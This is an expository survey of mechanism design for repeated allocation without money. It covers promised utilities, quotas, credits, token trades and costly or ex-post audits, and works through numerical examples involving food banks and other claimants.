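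The proof tracks the slope of the principal's payoff, which is how much her payoff changes per unit of extra utility she promises. Near a promise of 0, she can deliver any extra utility in high rounds, gaining 0.1 for every 0.6 she delivers, so the slope is 1/6. Near 0.52, she can deliver it only in low rounds, losing 0.1 for every 0.4, so the slope is −1/4. Under the optimal rule, today's slope equals the average of the slopes at the two promises that could follow. This makes the slope a martingale, and a martingale that stays within fixed limits must eventually settle down. Between 0.12 and 0.52, the two possible reports always lead to promises with different slopes, so the slope cannot settle there. The promise must therefore end at 0 or at 0.52.

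The same argument gives the odds. The principal picks the opening promise that maximises her payoff, where the slope is zero. The average of the final slopes must then be zero too:

P(none) × 1/6 = P(every unit) × 1/4.

The claimant therefore has a 60% chance of ending up with nothing and a 40% chance of ending up with every unit. The best opening promise in this example is about 0.35. An opening promise of 0.36 would make the odds close to even.

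The 60% and 40% depend only on the two values and the cost, not on patience or how often the high value occurs. If the cost rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the chance of ending up with nothing rises from 60% to 82%, because the principal starts with a lower promise.

At either end, the principal no longer uses the claimant's reports, so she either refuses units worth 0.6 or spends 0.5 on units worth 0.4. This happens late, so discounting keeps the loss small. Measured from the start, she earns about 0.055 per round, 92% of the first-best. At δ = 0.99 she earns about 0.058. A fivefold fall in 1 − δ cuts the loss by a little more than half, as expected from the √(1 − δ) rate that applies when values take only a few levels.

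The outcome is harder to defend to claimants. Two food banks could have the same needs on average and both report honestly, yet the one whose bad weeks came early would lose its deliveries forever, while the other would eventually receive trucks it barely wanted. The principal accepts this at the outset because the threat of an empty budget and the prospect of a full one are her only means of getting claimants to report honestly.

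### Why borrowers all end up poor

Thomas and Worrall's borrower fares worse than this in the long run. The borrower dislikes risk and has an income that varies from period to period, and a lender who cannot see that income offers insurance against low-income periods. If reporting low income brought help now without reducing what was promised for later, the borrower would always report it. The lender therefore gives help now and lowers the promise for later, much as Guo and Hörner's principal does after a claim.

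The borrower's promised utility falls without limit with probability 1, which economists call immiseration. This differs from polarisation because the two kinds of claimant value what they get differently. Bloedel, Krishna and Leukhina (2025), in *Insurance and Inequality with Persistent Private Information*, explain that money matters more to a poor person, so the lender can reward or punish a poor borrower with small sums. Making the borrower poorer over time lowers the cost of keeping them honest and lets the lender insure them better in the early periods. A claimant in Guo and Hörner's model values the tenth unit as much as the first, so making them poorer does not make them easier to keep honest in this way. Their promised utility is also bounded, since they can receive no fewer than zero units and no more than all of them.

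Myerson (2025), in *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment*, re-derives the immiseration result with a farming example. A borrower earns 2 in good periods and nothing in bad ones, with equal odds, and is risk-averse enough to accept a steady 0.76 instead. With a single lender, the best contract leads to ruin almost surely, yet the borrower would choose it at the start over anything competing lenders could offer, because it gives better protection in bad periods. If the borrower always keeps the right to deal with competing lenders, their wealth instead grows without limit.

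The ability to leave also matters in *Repeated Moral Hazard and One-Sided Commitment* (Phelan, 1993). If borrowers can quit a contract at the start of any period and sign with another firm, no firm can lower their promised utility below what its rivals offer. Firms still provide insurance, and borrowers' long-run prospects settle into a stable distribution instead of collapsing. An allocation scheme with a single principal has no rival to set such a floor.

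### What payments would change

If the principal in Guo and Hörner's model could charge money, she would set a price of 0.5 per unit. The claimant would buy a unit only when it was worth 0.6, and every round would be efficient. A charge against later units is a poor substitute for money because she can collect it only by distorting later allocations.

The comparison is less obvious when the supplier wants revenue. Guo and Hörner contrast their results with a 2005 model by Battaglini, which has the same two values and the same kind of good but a seller who maximises profit. Without money, the inefficiency comes at the end, whereas in Battaglini's model efficiency improves over time. Once the buyer first reports a high value, the seller supplies the efficient amount forever, and even a buyer who keeps reporting low values gets closer and closer to it. The seller accepts inefficiency early,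 when the buyer knows more than she does about what the contract is worth to the buyer. The buyer's present value is a poor guide to the distant future, so the seller can charge in advance for nearly all the benefit of those later rounds and wants to make it as large as possible.

Guo and Hörner also consider a principal who can pay the claimant but cannot charge them. She could then reward a low report with cash instead of a higher promise, but they find that she never does so if c − l is less than l. In the example, paying a low-value claimant not to claim a unit costs 0.4, while supplying the unit wastes only 0.1, so she would rather risk supplying too many units than pay for honest reports.

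### Values that persist

So far, each round's value has been independent of the last, but a food bank in a poor year probably expects another bad month. Guo and Hörner use a two-round example without discounting to show why this persistence weakens the charge. The cost is 9/4, and the first-round value is 3 or 1 with equal odds. The value stays the same in the second round with probability κ ≥ 1/2. If the principal could see the values, she would earn 0.75 on average over the two rounds at any κ.

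One option is a quota of one unit, which the claimant may use in either round. A claimant who values the unit at 3 in the first round uses the quota at once, while one who values it at 1 saves it, because they expect a value of 3 − 2κ in the second round, which is more than 1. The principal's payoff is 3/4 − κ. Quotas over many decisions work better and also apply to several claimants.

The optimal rule also offers the unit today, but a claimant who declines it gets tomorrow's unit only with probability 1/(3 − 2κ). This probability is just high enough to make a low-value claimant indifferent between accepting and declining, and it raises her payoff to (6 − 7κ)/(12 − 8κ).

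| | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value a low claimant expects tomorrow | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Chance of tomorrow's unit needed to make them decline today's | 50% | 71% |
| Principal's loss whenever she supplies tomorrow's unit | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Payoff from the quota | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Payoff from the optimal rule | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Persistence hurts the principal in two ways. A low-value claimant expects less from tomorrow's unit, so the principal has to promise it more often to get them to decline today's. When she keeps that promise, she is also more likely to be supplying someone whose value is still low. Beyond κ = 3/4, she prefers offering nothing to using a quota. The optimal rule is still worth using until κ = 6/7, after which she offers nothing.

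With an infinite horizon, Guo and Hörner can measure the effect of persistence only numerically. In one example, the values are 1 and 3, the cost is 2 and δ is 0.7, so the first-best is 0.5 per round. The principal earns about 0.24 when the value has a 10% chance of changing each round, and about 0.40 when that chance is 45%, which is close to independence. Persistence also shortens the efficient phase, because larger promises push the claimant to one of the two ends sooner. If the value never changes, later rounds are useless as a reward, so the principal decides once whether to supply every unit or none.

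Deterring misreports depends on whether a claimant with a low value now has reason to look forward to later rounds, so persistence in values need not help, even though it lets the principal check each report against the last. If the value alternated perfectly between high and low, the principal could let the claimant choose between receiving the good in every odd round and in every even round. A claimant with a low value in this round would choose to start in the next, so the principal would get the first-best without checking.

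Persistence also makes promises harder to track, because the same promise can be worth different amounts to an honest claimant and a liar. Guo and Hörner therefore track two promises, one for each value the claimant might have in the next round. Once that value is known, the current value adds no information about the future, so a claimant who lied in this round still does best by telling the truth in the next. Bloedel and colleagues use the same device in insurance with any finite number of income levels. They find that persistence speeds up immiseration, which occurs even when incomes are highly persistent, provided that they eventually drift back towards an average.

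### An entitlement to units in a row

Few claimants would understand a rule stated as a pair of promised utilities. Guo and Hörner show that the principal can instead state the optimal rule as a "quantified entitlement", the number of units the claimant may take in consecutive rounds with no questions asked. This holds whether or not the claimant's values persist from round to round.

A claimant with an entitlement of 23 could take the next 23 units. Each round uses up one unit, so a claimant who takes today's unit has 22 left. If they decline it, the principal adds just enough units to the end of the run to make a low-value claimant indifferent between today's unit and the extra ones. A fraction stands for a chance of one more unit, so an entitlement of 2.5 means two certain units and then a 50% chance of a third.

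In the earlier example with independent values, the entitlement changes as follows.

| Promised utility | Entitlement now | After taking the unit | After declining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.36 | 23.0 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| 0.48 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 62.5 |

A claimant who declines a unit gains about one extra unit at the end of a short run, but more than 13 at the end of a long one. The extra units come after all the others, so at δ = 0.95 a claimant with 50 units ahead of them needs many of them to make up for 0.4 today. In the first row, the entitlement shrinks slightly even though the claimant declined. Their promise is below 0.12, and they are on their way to getting nothing.

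When values persist, adding the units at the end also helps in another way. A claimant with a low value today will probably have a low value tomorrow, so an extra unit tomorrow would be worth little to them and waste the principal's money. Their current value barely predicts their value in round 50, so a unit promised for then is more likely to arrive when they need it. Discounting aside, the principal therefore has to add fewer units to a long entitlement than to a short one.

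This differs from a quota, which fixes the total in advance and lets the claimant choose when to use it. Under the entitlement, the total depends on the order of the reports, and a claimant may receive only a few units or an unlimited number.

The entitlement can also deter bad behaviour after the award. Guo and Hörner describe a lender who makes short-term loans and can see whether the borrower repays. Default wipes out the entitlement, so a borrower with many future loans to lose will repay, but one with few left might not. When the entitlement runs very low, the lender therefore stops lending for several rounds while it recovers through interest.

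### Holding the principal to her promises

The rule works only if the principal can commit to it, because it ends in outcomes she would like to undo. Once a claimant's promise has reached 0, the principal earns nothing from them and they get nothing from her. Both would agree to start again with an opening promise of 0.35, which would give the claimant 0.35 per round and the principal 0.055. But a claimant who expects a fresh start will not mind running the budget down, so the charge of 0.4 per claim will no longer deter them.

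At the other end, only the principal wants to change the arrangement. She earns 0.02 per round from always supplying the unit and could earn 0.055 by starting again, but the claimant would lose a third of their utility. If she could break her promise to always supply the unit, the claimant would have less reason to decline units earlier in the hope of reaching that end.

Guo and Hörner note that their optimal rule therefore fails when the two sides can renegotiate. A rule that survives renegotiation needs a minimum promise above zero, so that the claimant's budget recovers from that point instead of running out. Between the minimum and maximum promises, the principal can still set the charge for each claim in the same way. Permanent supply remains possible, but permanent exclusion does not. A principal who cannot commit to anything faces a harder problem, because she must want to keep each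 promise when it falls due.

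## Dividing future odds among several claimants

With a single claimant, the principal can keep a promise by supplying more units later. With several claimants and one item per round, any later item she promises to one is an item she can't give to another, so she must be able to keep all her promises at once. Balseiro and colleagues designed a rule for this case that doesn't check claims. As in the single-claimant rule, every claim reduces the claimant's later allocations, and what the claimant loses goes to the others.

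### Weighting the reports

The principal keeps a promised utility for each claimant, again as an average per round. Each round has three steps.

1. She turns the promises into weights. A claimant with a lower promise gets a lower weight.
2. She multiplies each report by its claimant's weight and gives the item to the claimant with the highest product.
3. She updates the promises. The higher a claimant's report, the lower their own new promise and the higher the others'.

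A claimant who reports high values round after round ends up with a low weight and then wins only when their need is well above everyone else's.

Suppose two food banks, East and West, compete for one truck a week. Their values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and δ is 0.9. The higher of two such values averages 2/3, so each bank gets 1/3 a week on average under the first-best.

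### What a report costs

With equal weights, East wins if West's value is below East's report r, which has probability r. Let C(r) be East's loss in later rounds from reporting r, discounted to the present. If East's value is v, its expected net gain is v·r − C(r). Reporting truthfully is best for East if this expression peaks at r = v, so the slope of C at v must equal v. Since a report of 0 causes no later loss, C(v) = v²/2.

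The principal imposes this charge by lowering East's promise from next week onward. She divides the charge by δ because the loss comes a week later, and multiplies it by 1 − δ to turn a total into a weekly average. A report of v therefore lowers the promise by (0.1/0.9) × v²/2, compared with a report of 0. The largest possible reduction is about 0.056, a sixth of East's average utility of 1/3.

If East's value is 0.5 and it reports 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, which is worth 0.25 today. The charge rises from 0.125 to 0.5, so East loses 0.125 overall by lying.

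With equal weights and uniformly distributed values, the charge of v²/2 equals a bank's average payment in a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the other bank's value and the loser pays nothing. With unequal weights or another distribution, the charge is v·P(v) minus the area under P between 0 and v, where P(v) is the claimant's chance of winning with value v. Unlike a Vickrey payment, the charge depends on the report and not on who wins, so East is charged for a high report even if West reports a higher one. In that case West's charge is larger, and it goes to East.

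Suppose the principal has promised each bank 0.267, which is 80% of 1/3. The new promises are then

own new promise = 0.259 + 0.056 × (the other bank's report² − own report²).

If East reports 0.9 and West reports 0.4, East gets the truck. East's promise then falls to 0.223, and West's rises to 0.295. Given that gap, the rule sets East's weight next week to 0.86 times West's. East's chance of winning falls from 50% to 43%, and a report of 0.9 from East loses to any report above 0.77 from West.

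### Promises that later allocations can pay

The principal can't promise each bank the full 1/3. If she did, and East reported 1 and West 0, the new promises would be 0.278 and 0.389, or 0.667 in total. But with promises that far apart, even a principal who could see every value could deliver only 0.662 in total, because unequal weights sometimes send the truck to the bank that needs it less.

Balseiro and colleagues avoid this with an idea from a 1990 paper by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti on repeated games. A set of promises is self-generating if, for every combination of promises in it, the principal can choose today's allocation and tomorrow's promises so that truth is the best report, the two together deliver what she promised, and tomorrow's promises are again in the set whatever the claimants report. She can then keep every promise indefinitely, using later allocations alone.

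One simple self-generating set contains all pairs of promises to East and West that add up to 0.5 or less. To deliver 0.3 to East and 0.2 to West, the principal ignores the reports and each week gives the truck to East with 60% probability and to West with 40%. As with strict alternation, neither can gain by lying, but the truck's average value is 0.5 instead of 0.667.

To do better, Balseiro and colleagues take all the utilities that a fully informed principal could deliver, shrink them by a common factor, and prove that the shrunken set is self-generating. The example uses their illustrative factor of 80%. When each claimant's promise is 0.267, even reports of 1 and 0 lead to new promises of 0.204 and 0.315. These add up to 0.519, which is within the 0.527 that the shrunken set allows for two promises that far apart.

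### When a promise nears zero

A claimant who has reported many high values may have a promise so low that the next reduction would push it below zero, and the principal can't make that reduction. Balseiro and colleagues therefore set a threshold, 0.1 in their illustration. With two claimants, once either promise falls below the threshold, the principal ignores all later reports and allocates by lottery. A bank with a promise of 0.09 then gets the truck in 18% of weeks, since the truck is worth 0.5 to it in an average week.

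The single-claimant rule ends with the claimant getting every unit or none, whereas this one eventually freezes both claimants at odds that can lie anywhere in between. Even a claimant who never lied can be left with an 18% chance of winning. The odds eventually freeze because the principal always delivers a little more than she owes. In the example, each bank gets 1/3 a week on average while she owes it 0.267, so the average promise falls to 0.259 after one week. The promises took an average of 409 rounds to reach the threshold in one set of simulations and 1,396 in another with more patient claimants. Until then, the allocation was close to the first-best.

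With three or more claimants, the principal fixes the chance of winning each item only for a claimant whose promise has fallen too low. The others continue to divide the remaining chance under the weighted rule.

### How fast the loss shrinks

For two claimants with smoothly distributed values, the loss is of order 1 − δ, the fastest rate possible. It arises because the principal must set the opening promises below the first-best, which leaves her some slack. Each round moves the two promises apart by an amount proportional to 1 − δ. Near equal promises, the total she can deliver falls with the square of the gap between them, so one round lowers that total by an amount of order (1 − δ)². She also recovers a fraction 1 − δ of her slack each round, because she delivers more today than she promised. Slack of order 1 − δ is therefore enough to offset the reduction.

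When values take only a few levels, the best point is usually a corner instead of a smooth peak, and the deliverable total falls in proportion to the distance from it. Blanchard and Jaillet show how large the resulting loss is. If the principal rounds off the corner with a curve of radius r, she gives up welfare of order r at the corner and needs slack of order (1 − δ)/r along the curve. The sum of these two losses is smallest when r is about √(1 − δ), so the overall loss is also of order √(1 − δ).

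For more than two claimants, Balseiro and colleagues could guarantee only a loss of order (1 − δ)^(1/(n+4)), where n is the number of claimants. With three claimants and δ = 0.99, this is 0.52 before constants, so the guarantee is almost uninformative. Blanchard and Jaillet restored a guarantee of order 1 − δ for any number of claimants. They also found that the loss depends mostly on how often claimants have nearly equal needs. The table leaves out constants.

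| How the values are distributed | Loss with discount factor δ | At δ = 0.99 | Average loss per round over T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed levels, and some claimant never ties for the highest value | √(1 − δ) | 10% | 1/√T |
| One claimant has two levels, and the other rarely has a value near the lower one | (1 − δ)^(3/4) | 3.2% | About 1/T^(3/4) |
| Spread smoothly over a shared range | 1 − δ | 1% | About 1/T |
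| Every claimant sometimes ties with another for the highest value | Falls exponentially in 1/√(1 − δ) | Depends on the distributions | About 1/T |

Near-ties help because they let the principal keep her promises without losing welfare. North's value is 10 or 2 and South's is 8 or 1, so they never tie, and every truck she gives to one of them as a reward or takes away as a charge wastes some welfare. If South's high value were also 10, both would need the truck equally in a quarter of weeks. She could then keep her promises by choosing between them in those weeks, and the loss would fall into the last row of the table.

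With a fixed number of rounds T, the average loss can't fall faster than 1/T, because the last round works like a single allocation and adds a fixed loss. The exact rate is unknown even for two claimants with uniformly distributed values. Blanchard and Jaillet show that the total loss in this case lies between a constant and a multiple of ln T, and they conjecture that it grows in proportion to ln T.

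### Quotas and credits

Promised utilities are hard to explain to a food bank. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) use a simpler rule that lets each claimant report each value only as often as it is expected to come up. Over 100 weeks, North may report a value of 10 in 50 weeks and a value of 2 in the other 50, and the highest report each week wins. Since North can't exaggerate on average, it does best to save its 50 high reports for weeks of real need.

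Truthful reporting is only approximately optimal under a quota, because the number of weeks in which North's need is 10 rarely equals the quota exactly. Over 100 weeks, that number differs from the quota of 50 by four on average, so North has to make about four false reports, or 4% of the total. Over 10,000 weeks it has to make about 40, or 0.4%.

Balseiro and colleagues adapted quotas to infinitely repeated allocation between two claimants by resetting them at the start of each cycle. The cycles have to be short enough that discounting within them matters little. Otherwise, a rival could use up its high reports in the first half of each cycle and leave the other claimant with the later items, which are worth less today. But quotas force a larger share of false reports in shorter cycles, so the loss can't shrink faster than √(1 − δ).

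Quotas protect claimants from each other. A claimant who reports truthfully for as long as the quota allows gets close to their first-best utility whatever the other claimant does, because the other's reports must also match the expected pattern. Every equilibrium is therefore nearly efficient under quotas, but not necessarily under the weighted rule.

Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer replaced the separate quotas with a single budget of credits. In each round, the principal runs an auction that would work with money but charges credits instead. Blanchard and Jaillet report that when values take a few levels, the average loss is of order 1/T, but claimants can still gain up to about √(log T/T) per round by misreporting. If truthful reporting has to be exactly optimal, the loss is usually of order 1/√T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the principal can choose between a loss of 0.01% with gains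 from lying of up to 3%, and a loss of 1% with no gains from lying.

Guo, Conitzer and Reeves (2009) earlier used tokens that claimants give one another. Combe, Nora and Tercieux (2025) explain in *Dynamic assignment without money* that a claimant who badly needs the item today can give the other tokens to raise their chance of winning, and the other can use those tokens later. The method achieves at least 75% of the first-best if the claimants are patient enough, but Balseiro and colleagues note that this share need not approach 100% as they become more patient.

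| Rule | What the principal must know | Is truth optimal? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted promises | Value distributions and δ | Exactly, if the others are truthful | 1 − δ when values are spread smoothly |
| Quotas | Value distributions | Approximately | √(1 − δ) at best |
| Auctions with credits | Value distributions | Approximately | About 1/T per round when values take a few levels |
| Tokens paid between claimants | Value distributions | Exactly, if the others are truthful | Up to 25%, even with very patient claimants |

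### Guarantees that need no knowledge of values

The principal may not know the distributions, and without prices she may not even be able to compare one claimant's value of 8 with another's value of 7. Lin, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem*, describe a line of work that began with this objection. Instead of aiming for the first-best, researchers study what each claimant can be sure of getting even if all the others conspire against them.

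Each claimant has a fair share of the items, such as a quarter. For a claimant with a quarter share, ideal utility is what they would get by receiving the item in the quarter of rounds when they value it most. Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer showed in a separate 2021 paper that a claimant can always secure half of their ideal utility by bidding credits in a repeated first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid.

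*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) reaches the same figure with a minimum price of 2 credits. Suppose four claimants have 25 credits each for 100 rounds, and one of them bids 2 in her best 25 rounds. The other three have 75 credits together, so they can win at most 37 rounds. They can't see which rounds matter most to her, so on average more than half of her 25 rounds stay open, and her credits pay for 12 of them. The others can claim great need as often as they like, but each win uses credits they could have spent blocking her later.

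No rule can guarantee every claimant their full ideal utility. Suppose each of n claimants independently needs the item with probability 1/n in each round and otherwise has no use for it. When n is large, nobody needs the item in about 37% of rounds, and several claimants may need it at once in the others. Even a fully informed principal can then give each claimant only about 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of their ideal utility. With four claimants, the maximum is 68%.

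Researchers have moved closer to this ceiling. A fixed bid can't secure more than half, because the others know exactly what to bid to beat it. In *Online Resource Sharing*, Lin, Hall and colleagues (2025) raised the guarantee to 2 − √2, or about 59%, by having the claimant draw each bid at random from a range. They also proved that drawing every bid from the same distribution can't guarantee more than 60% in that auction.

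*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (Lin, Fikioris and colleagues, 2025) got past 60% by removing the choice of bid. Claimants only say whether they want the item, and the principal picks at random among those who do. If k claimants asked, the winner pays 8/3 × k/(k+1) credits, which is 1.33 if nobody else asked, 1.78 if one other did, and close to 2.67 if many did. A claimant who asks in the quarter of rounds they value most secures 62.5% of their ideal utility. If their credits run out, they have already won often enough to reach that level. If their credits last, they still win that often because the others had to spend heavily to block them.

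These worst-case figures can look poor in ordinary cases. The table applies them to four claimants whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in which case ideal utility is 0.219 per round and the first-best gives each claimant 0.2.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of ideal utility, whatever the values | Guaranteed utility per round with evenly spread values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation | 25% | 0.125 |
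| Credits, fixed bid | 50% | 0.109 |
| Credits, random bid | 59% | 0.128 |
| Credits, price depends on demand | 62.5% | 0.137 |
| Credits, bid adapts to budgets and rounds left | 68% | 0.200 |

Simple rotation beats the fixed-bid guarantee when needs vary only moderately. It works poorly for a claimant with rare, urgent needs, because their turn seldom comes when they need it.

The last row comes from *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (Csóka, 2026). It uses the same auction as Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, but the claimant's bids depend on the number of rounds left and on their share of all remaining credits. With equal budgets, a claimant secures the utility they would get under the first-best if everyone else's values followed the same distribution as theirs, minus a loss that becomes negligible over many rounds. Each claimant needs to know only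 their own distribution, and the principal doesn't need to know any. In any equilibrium, no other allocation could raise every claimant's utility by a factor of more than 1.283.

Claimants won't necessarily follow a strategy just because it guarantees them a result against hostile rivals. Under the 62.5% rule, asking only in one's best quarter is not the best response when everyone else does the same, because they all finish with unspent credits. With equal shares, raising the prices by about 2% makes this strategy an approximate equilibrium but lowers the guarantee to 61%. The 2025 paper on robust equilibria instead caps the number of requests and fixes the odds for every possible group of requesters. Its strategy guarantees 50% against hostile rivals and at least 63% when everyone follows it. Always choosing the requester who has won least relative to their share also guarantees 50%, but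 that rule has no equilibrium in which claimants ask whenever their value passes a fixed threshold.

*Robust Pseudo-Markets* proves that no rule without money can guarantee everyone more than half of their ideal utility if claimants sometimes need the item for many rounds in a row. The guarantee improves if requests can wait. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (Lin, Onyeze and colleagues, 2026) studies a shared computer whose users have queues of jobs that may expire. As expiry becomes rarer and the horizon longer, the guarantee approaches 100%.

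The rule also deters exaggeration directly. Users report how many important jobs they have waiting, and the principal picks at random among those who report any. For each pair of users, she tracks how much more one user's reports have reduced the other's expected service than she would expect from honest reports. This running total is the first user's debt to the second. An honest user's reports add nothing to it on average, so an honest user rarely runs up a large debt. When a user's debt to anyone passes a limit, the principal makes that user report zero jobs for a while.

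### Needs that change for good

Most of these rules assume that a claimant's needs follow the same long-run pattern over time. North's quota is based on its need being 10 in half of all weeks. If a factory closes and North's need is then 10 in nine weeks out of ten, an honest North runs out of high reports a little over halfway through the quota period. The principal can't tell this from exaggeration, because both produce too many high reports.

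Credits have the same weakness. Cai, Li and Wu (2026), in *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling*, study the allocation of many items at once and point out that a budget fixed in advance reveals which items a claimant wants most, but not how much the claimant wants the items overall, so a food bank whose needs have all doubled bids as it did before. They show that when very high values are rare, credits can achieve a vanishing share of what a scheme with hurdles such as queues and paperwork could.

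For very large groups, Combe and colleagues drop the assumption of a stable pattern. Each claimant draws one random budget of virtual money at the start and spends it over time on items with posted prices, somewhat as French teachers use points to move between schools. Since no single claimant can affect the prices, spending on what they want most is exactly optimal, even if today's needs depend on yesterday's. The principal still has to know how preferences are distributed across the group to set the prices.

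*Prior-free dynamic allocation under limited liability* (Chassang and Kapon, 2022) requires no distribution of the claimants' values, which may follow any pattern over time. The claimants use the item to produce something, as farmers do with water, and can pay only out of what they produce. In each round, the principal draws a random group of claimants and makes the best allocation for that group based on their reports. Each claimant in the group then owes the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge for that allocation.

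A claimant who exaggerates takes items that others would have used better, and so tends to owe more than they can produce. A failed harvest can also leave an honest claimant unable to pay, so the principal doesn't treat one missed payment as proof of a lie. She keeps a running total of the claimant's shortfall and leaves them out of the group with a probability that rises with that total. The probability never reaches 100%, and a claimant who resumes paying soon gets back in.

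Because exclusion is reversible, her threats are easier to believe than threats of permanent elimination. After any history, continuing to follow the rule is nearly efficient, so she has little reason to abandon it. Truthful reporting is only approximately optimal for the claimants, but the gains from lying vanish as the number of rounds grows. The claimants could also collude by taking turns and reporting low values to keep their payments down.

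The rule depends on payments, even if they come late and only from claimants who can afford them, and a food bank that gives its truckload away has nothing to pay with. The rule also assumes that past allocations don't affect current values. This assumption fails for anything that claimants can store, since a food bank that received a truckload last week needs the next one less.

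## Audits after the award and how often to use them

Quotas, credits and weighted promises hurt honest claimants as well as liars, whereas checks let the principal punish only proven lies. Each check uses some of her resources, so she wants to make as few as she can while still preventing lies.

### Checking before the award

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, studied a principal who can check a claimant before awarding an item. In their model, every claimant wants the item and reports what the award would be worth to the principal, as when researchers apply to a funding agency. If a check exposes a lie, the principal gives the item to someone else. A claimant therefore gains nothing from a lie that is certain to be checked. This deterrent doesn't depend on later rounds, so it also works on someone who will never apply again.

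If four claimants have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.18, choosing at random yields 0.5 on average, and always checking the highest report yields 0.8 − 0.18 = 0.62. The best rule names one claimant as the favourite in advance. If the other three all report less than 0.6, the favourite gets the item without a check. Otherwise the principal checks the highest of the four reports and, if it is true, gives that claimant the item. The principal avoids the check in 22% of cases and averages 0.636 after the cost of checks.

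The threshold is 0.6 because that is where the gain from a check equals its cost of 0.18. The favourite's value averages 0.5. If the best rival reports t, choosing the better of the two yields (1 + t²)/2 on average, a gain of t²/2, which exceeds 0.18 only if t is above 0.6. The favourite can't gain by lying, because only the others' reports determine whether the principal skips the check. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal rule is of this kind or a random mixture of such rules. The favourite is more likely to be a claimant who is expensive to check, or whose value is usually high or predictable.

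### When the liar has already had the item

A principal often learns whether a report was true too late to withhold the award. For example, a food bank's clients may have eaten the tinned fruit before an auditor visits.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2016), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-Post Verification and Limited Penalties*, model a single award. After making it, the principal learns the winner's true value for free and can destroy a fixed fraction f of what the prize is worth to the winner. For example, a college can withdraw the rest of a scholarship, and an employer can dismiss a new hire after a probation period.

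Giving the prize to the highest report doesn't deter lying, even with this penalty. With four claimants, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f = 50%, a claimant with a value of 0.2 would win honestly in 0.8% of cases. If they claimed 1 against honest rivals, they would be certain to win and would keep half the prize. The same lie benefits anyone with a value below about 0.79. Once they all claim 1, claimants with higher values have to claim 1 as well, and the prize goes to one of the four at random.

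To keep reports truthful, the principal must give low-value claimants at least 1 − f times the most favoured claimants' probability of winning. Lying then gains them nothing, because the smaller prize offsets the higher chance of winning. With few claimants, the principal does best to set a floor and a ceiling on reports and choose the highest, breaking ties at random. With many, she asks each claimant only whether their value is above a threshold, shortlists everyone who says yes and some of those who say no, and draws the winner from the list. At f = 50%, she has to shortlist about half of the low-value claimants.

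Audits also cost money in Li's *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (2017). If a report wins with probability P and the principal audits the winner with probability Q, a liar who sends it can expect P × (1 − fQ) of the prize's worth, where f is the share of that worth a caught liar loses. To deter lying, this must not exceed the lowest-value claimants' chance of winning when they report honestly. If that chance is 10% and f is 60%, a report that wins 18% of the time needs an audit probability of 74%, and one that wins 25% of the time needs 100%. If high reports won 30% of the time, even auditing every winner would not deter lying. The principal therefore audits nobody at the bottom, some winners in the middle and, if there are enough claimants, every winner at the top. Li's model reduces to that of Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk when audits are free, and to that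 of Ben-Porath and colleagues when f is 100%.

A principal who gives out truckloads of food cannot destroy part of the award as a penalty. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention one substitute, in which a government agency blacklists a charity from future grants. In repeated allocation without payments, all punishment must likewise come from later rounds.

### A fixed chance of an audit

Dai and colleagues (2025, revised May 2026) start with a rule that picks the highest report, audits each round with a fixed probability p, and eliminates any claimant caught lying. With K claimants and T rounds, the principal makes pT audits on average and loses at most K(K − 1)/p in welfare. To prove this bound, they note that every claimant can report honestly throughout, so in equilibrium each gets at least what honesty would give them. An honest claimant wins every round in which their value is the highest,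 except when a rival wins by overstating. Each such win exposes the rival to elimination with probability p, so a rival can do this at most 1/p times on average. Together, the K − 1 rivals take at most (K − 1)/p rounds from the honest claimant, each worth no more than 1. Adding up this loss over all K claimants gives K(K − 1)/p.

The argument uses no information about the distributions of values and covers every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The table applies it to five claimants and 10,000 rounds. The last column compares the loss with the first-best total of 8,333 for evenly spread values.

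| Audit probability | Expected audits | Largest possible loss | Loss as a share of the first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | 2.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 2,000 | 24% |

Cutting audits tenfold raises the possible loss tenfold. At a 1% audit rate the guarantee is weak, though still better than the 40% loss from choosing at random. The true loss may be much smaller, because the proof counts each lie as if it harmed every rival, when it takes the item from only one.

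No single audit probability p suits the whole scheme. An honest claimant in this example expects 1/6 per round, or about 1,667 over 10,000 rounds. At the start, a p of 0.06% would deter a lie that gains 1, so 1% is about 17 times what the principal needs. But 1% deters such a lie only if the claimant still expects at least 100 from later rounds, so it stops working when fewer than 600 rounds remain. Raising p to 10% extends the deterrence until 60 rounds remain, but the principal then uses nearly all of her 1,000 audits in rounds where a fraction of them would have been enough.

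A single p also ignores how much more some claimants have to lose than others.

### Matching the audits to what the winner would lose

Suppose for now that the principal knows the distributions, and therefore the utility V that each claimant expects from the remaining rounds. Auditing a winner with probability p deters a lie that gains 1 if p × V is at least 1, so she audits each winner with probability 1/V, or with certainty if V is below 1. If a claimant expects μ per round and k rounds remain, V is about k × μ.

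| Rounds left | Claimant who expects 0.2 per round | Claimant who expects 0.02 per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 100%, but a lie may still pay |
| 4 | 100%, but a lie may still pay | 100%, but a lie may still pay |

Even if a lie is certain to be detected and this can't deter it, detection limits each claimant to one winning lie, so the total loss is on the order of K, the number of claimants.

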